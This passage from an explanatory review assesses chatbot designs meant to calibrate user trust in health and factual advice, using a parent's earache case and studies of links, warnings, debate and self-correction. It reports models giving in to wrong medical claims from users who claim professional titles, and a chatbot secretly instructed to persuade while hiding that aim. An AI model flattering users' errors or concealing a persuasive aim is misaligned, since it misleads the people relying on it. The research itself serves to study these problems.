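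For health advice, the evidence is weaker and less encouraging. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's high fever. A tentative tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. People had some ability to spot inaccurate answers, trusting them about two points less on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% still judged each one accurate. The study didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, and no clinician checked which answers were right.

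In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right, but expressing doubt still weakened its influence. Doubt might be more useful later, when the doctor disagrees. A parent who had read that some doctors prefer to wait would recognise the doctor's advice to wait as one of the options. These trials didn't test this because they didn't include a later correction.

### Links to sources and visible contradictions

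Links let readers check an answer against something the model didn't write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from an invented LLM called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
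|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as a good design should. Adding links to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by about six points without lowering agreement with right ones, but more than three-quarters of people still accepted the wrong answer.

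Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question.

These links were also unusually good, leading to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages that tended to contradict the wrong answers. A chatbot that picks pages supporting its own mistake could have the opposite effect. In the study of physicians described earlier, a supporting citation made wrong advice much harder to resist.

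Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, and 83% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

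Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such contradictions to users. Software could look for them within an answer, or ask the model the same question several times and show where its answers differ. Neither check would catch an explanation that is consistent but wrong, like the one the parent read.

### Explanations for both sides

A chatbot could also set out the case for and against its conclusion, so that the parent would read the doctor's argument before seeing the doctor. In their fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each claim might be true and why it might be false. People judged more claims correctly with these two-sided explanations than with a one-sided explanation that was wrong, but fewer than with one that was right. Overall, two-sided explanations did no better than the Wikipedia paragraphs. People mostly chose the side with the stronger case,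 which leads to the right answer only if the model argues better for the truth. ChatGPT also sometimes reached the same verdict on both sides, despite its instructions.

Another design has two models argue with each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds while a person judged, and compared this with a single copy that argued one side and answered the person's questions. It reports that debate helped people assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise found that debate helped human judges, but not weaker AI models in the same role. This is a problem for any plan to have a weaker model judge the debate for the user.

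Two-sided explanations suit the earache because the AAP accepts both options. If the parent had read the case for each, the doctor would have recommended an option the parent had already seen supported. For a question such as whether the earth is flat, the same format would make a false belief look more respectable than it is.

### Asking people to think first

Other designs change what the user has to do instead of changing the answer. Cognitive forcing functions, which designers borrowed from medicine and aviation, interrupt people before they accept advice. Users might have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or write down why the AI might be wrong.

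According to the review *AI Watchdog* (2026), these interruptions reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in a trial where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with an AI's help, three versions of the interruptions failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The review identified no test of these interruptions against manipulative design in longer chatbot conversations.

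According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective cognitive forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes the same trade-off and tests explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. A company that made its chatbot frustrating could lose users to a competitor whose chatbot simply answers.

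Committing to an answer first could backfire when a correction comes later. If the parent writes that the girl probably needs antibiotics, gives a reason, and then reads a chatbot's agreement, the firefighter experiments suggest that the parent would be harder to correct, because people hold on to beliefs they have explained themselves. Asking why the answer might be wrong avoids this problem and resembles the remedy Anderson and colleagues proposed.

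Prompting users to check a chatbot's answer works best when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A parent can't check a child's eardrum but can look up the guideline on ear infections in a few minutes. Quick feedback also helps. Jones and colleagues found that people became much warier of an unreliable adviser when they learned the right answers, but for most health questions nobody is available to provide them.

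### Warnings about the AI

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label the week before the requirement took effect, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Nearly all the participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

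A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that aim. This halved the effect, to 6.3 points. People in this group also argued back more and didn't end the conversation early. The researchers tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so any one of these could have made people wary.

A general warning may work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that LLMs make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%), or only about two points out of 100, without measurably reducing trust in AI.

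A more elaborate design teaches people how LLMs work by having them play the part of one being trained. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), the odds that an AI would persuade people were 42% lower with this training. If half of people would otherwise have been persuaded, about 37% would be after the training. The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = .045).

#### When the AI is right

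*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a warning also makes people resist accurate claims, which none of these three trials did. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking with ChatGPT, some of them read that it had learned from sources biased against their own political party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then argued for the economists' view.

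The stronger version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from the other party, reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely gave up their misconception was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. People who saw this warning wrote longer replies and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

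The AI had the doctor's role in this experiment, and the warning made it less effective. *Just the Facts* reports a more hopeful result. Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, and found no clear drop in its effect. Perhaps people object more to an adviser they think belongs to the other side than to one that openly disagrees with them. A warning may also weaken good evidence less than it weakens a one-sided political case.

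A small trial of misinformation judgments suggests the same trade-off. In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) found that participants agreed less with wrong advice when the display included a note on the AI's limits, and possibly less with right advice too. The statistical evidence for both differences was limited.

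### Letting the chatbot deliver the correction

Self-correction is one of the few designs that researchers have tested as a correction made after the false claim. In the experiment with Drew and Dr. Kerry, Sen and Lee found that belief in the false claim fell by similar amounts whoever corrected it, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Besides announcing its mistake, Drew asked for the user's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited the user to think again. Several participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that it had "reinforced my trust". The published statistics cover only 102 of the 120 participants, so the difference in trust is based on about 34 people in each group.

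Preserving trust isn't always good. Drew made the same mistake in every group, so it was no more reliable when it corrected itself than when Dr. Kerry corrected it. If users trust a chatbot more after an error, they may trust it more than its record justifies. But a chatbot that has changed its answer is less likely to contradict the doctor when the parent consults it again in the evening.

Drew also followed a script, whereas a real chatbot has to discover its own mistake. A fresh copy of the model could review the conversation. One did so in the corrective debriefs of the conspiracy experiments, but the researchers had told it that the first AI was misleading people. In the earache case, the most likely trigger for a correction is the parent typing what the doctor said.

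#### Deferring to a professional

A chatbot could give extra weight to a doctor's judgment when a user reports it. The closest evidence is about users who say they are medical professionals themselves. *Why LLMs Give In* tested how often models accept wrong medical claims from different users. In longer conversations, the odds that a model accepted a wrong claim were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The odds were 2.19 times as high for users who claimed to be medical students and 1.23 times as high for those who claimed to be nurses.

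Models therefore already defer to medical titles, even when the person is wrong. They also deferred more to students than to nurses, which is hard to justify by what each group knows about patients. A design that only increased deference would make the chatbot support the girl's doctor, but also a doctor who was mistaken. It would be better for the chatbot to ask what the doctor found, explain how that changes its assessment, and point out anything that still doesn't fit.

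In the same tests, giving in was 2.8 times as common in longer conversations as in single exchanges. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding from SycEval that a false claim in the first question was more dangerous than one raised later. It is unclear whether the parent should start a new conversation or continue the old one.

Many chatbots already refer users to professionals. Chen and colleagues quote the OpenAI guidelines in force during their hospital experiment, which instructed models to give medical information without definitive advice and to refer people to licensed professionals. Doctors found patients who had access to the chatbot easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but those patients were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to say they would follow the doctor's advice. A referral evidently doesn't ensure that patients will agree with the doctor.

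### Helping the doctor make her case

A doctor who can't redesign the chatbot can still change how she corrects it. The memory experiments suggest that she should offer another cause, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that she should address the patient's actual reasons. Rani and colleagues note that successful AI conversations combined counterevidence with alternative explanations aimed at the person's arguments. We therefore can't tell from those conversations how much an alternative explanation adds by itself.

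A doctor could apply this by first asking the parent what the chatbot said. She would then know to mention that infection very rarely spreads to the bone, as well as explaining why the ear hurts and why it will probably heal. She could put the same points in a short message for the parent to read that evening.

The best evidence for a written message comes from the version of the conspiracy experiment in which people read a single tailored text instead of having a conversation. The text had most of the conversation's effect, and only 0.8% of people dropped out, compared with 5.1% of those who had the full conversation. Costello and colleagues also found that beliefs shared by friends and family weren't detectably harder to change, which is mildly encouraging for a doctor whose patient has already discussed the diagnosis at home.

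#### Drafting the message with AI

Doctors don't have time to write tailored messages, so an AI could write the first draft. Patients seem to like such drafts. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,455 people rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. They were less satisfied when told that an AI wrote the reply, but more than 75% were satisfied whoever wrote it.

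It is less clear whether drafts save doctors' time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a pilot in which 162 clinicians received 9,621 drafts and used about 20% of them. They spent as long on their replies as before but felt less burdened and exhausted. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that clinicians edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. The drafts were also longer than clinicians' own replies, which may help when answering a 500-word explanation.

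Patients might also think less of a doctor who uses AI. Some experiments summarised in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that patients rated such doctors as less competent or less trustworthy, while others found no loss of trust.

These studies measured satisfaction, workload and trust, not whether a draft corrected a false belief. *Beyond Detection* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. It tested ED2D, a system in which several AI agents debate a claim and then explain their verdict. People identified false claims correctly 63.6% of the time without help and 80.4% of the time after reading one of ED2D's correct debunkings. But ED2D's verdict was wrong for 99 of the 448 claims in the underlying test, or 22%, so someone who knows the answer, such as the doctor in the earache example, has to read the draft before it goes out.

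### Would people do as well with the same evidence?

*Just the Facts* suggested that people might do as well as the AI with comparable evidence, but did not test this because it had no human persuaders. The contest between AIs and debaters comes closest to testing it. Coaching barely helped the debaters, which looks discouraging at first.

But even after coaching, the debaters gave much less evidence than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the debaters made only 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before, going from about three to about four and a half, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. The debaters probably knew far more than they had time to type.

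The AI restricted to human speed and length still made about 12 claims, and the coached debaters tied with it while making fewer than half as many. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found a difference of about a point between people and AI. Whether it favoured the AI or the people depended on whether they included the restricted AI, and in both cases the difference could have been zero.

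This supports the suggestion, although the researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims persuaders made. The HPV trial supports it too, since a government leaflet did at least as well as two chatbots. A written follow-up would remove the limit that held the debaters back, because the doctor could spend ten minutes writing a message that the parent reads in one. Neither study included people whose belief a chatbot had already explained, so they don't show whether a follow-up would work in that case.

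### What users lose when the chatbot is right

A design that makes a chatbot less convincing can leave users worse off, because the chatbot is often right. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and people respond to it as they did in that experiment:

| What comes with the answer | Questions people would get right |
|---|---|
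| Nothing | 63% |
| Links | 69% |
| Explanation | 72% |
| Explanation and links | 74% |

Replacing the explanation with links protects people best when the AI is wrong, but they would get fewer answers right overall unless the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. Giving people both the explanation and the links works better than the explanation alone at any level of AI accuracy. The questions in that experiment were unusually hard, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to everyday use, but the same comparison would be worth making for any design.

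Blanket warnings do badly by this standard. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, and a warning reduces its influence by 28% whether it is right or wrong, the warning weakens nine good answers for every bad one. That is worthwhile only if believing a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as believing a true one does good. A false answer could do that much harm if it told someone with a bleed in the brain to lie down in a dark room. In the earache case, the harm was a course of antibiotics that another doctor might well have prescribed.

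The objection is weaker against designs whose effect depends on whether the answer is true. The truth instruction removed most of the false persuasion with no detectable loss of accurate persuasion, and good links helped people whether the answer was right or wrong. Improving the doctor's correction does no harm when she and the chatbot agree, but when they disagree and she is wrong, a clear message that answers all the patient's reasons will make her mistake more convincing. The patient with shingles and no rash got the right diagnosis by taking the AI's suggestion to a second doctor, and might not have gone if the first had argued better.
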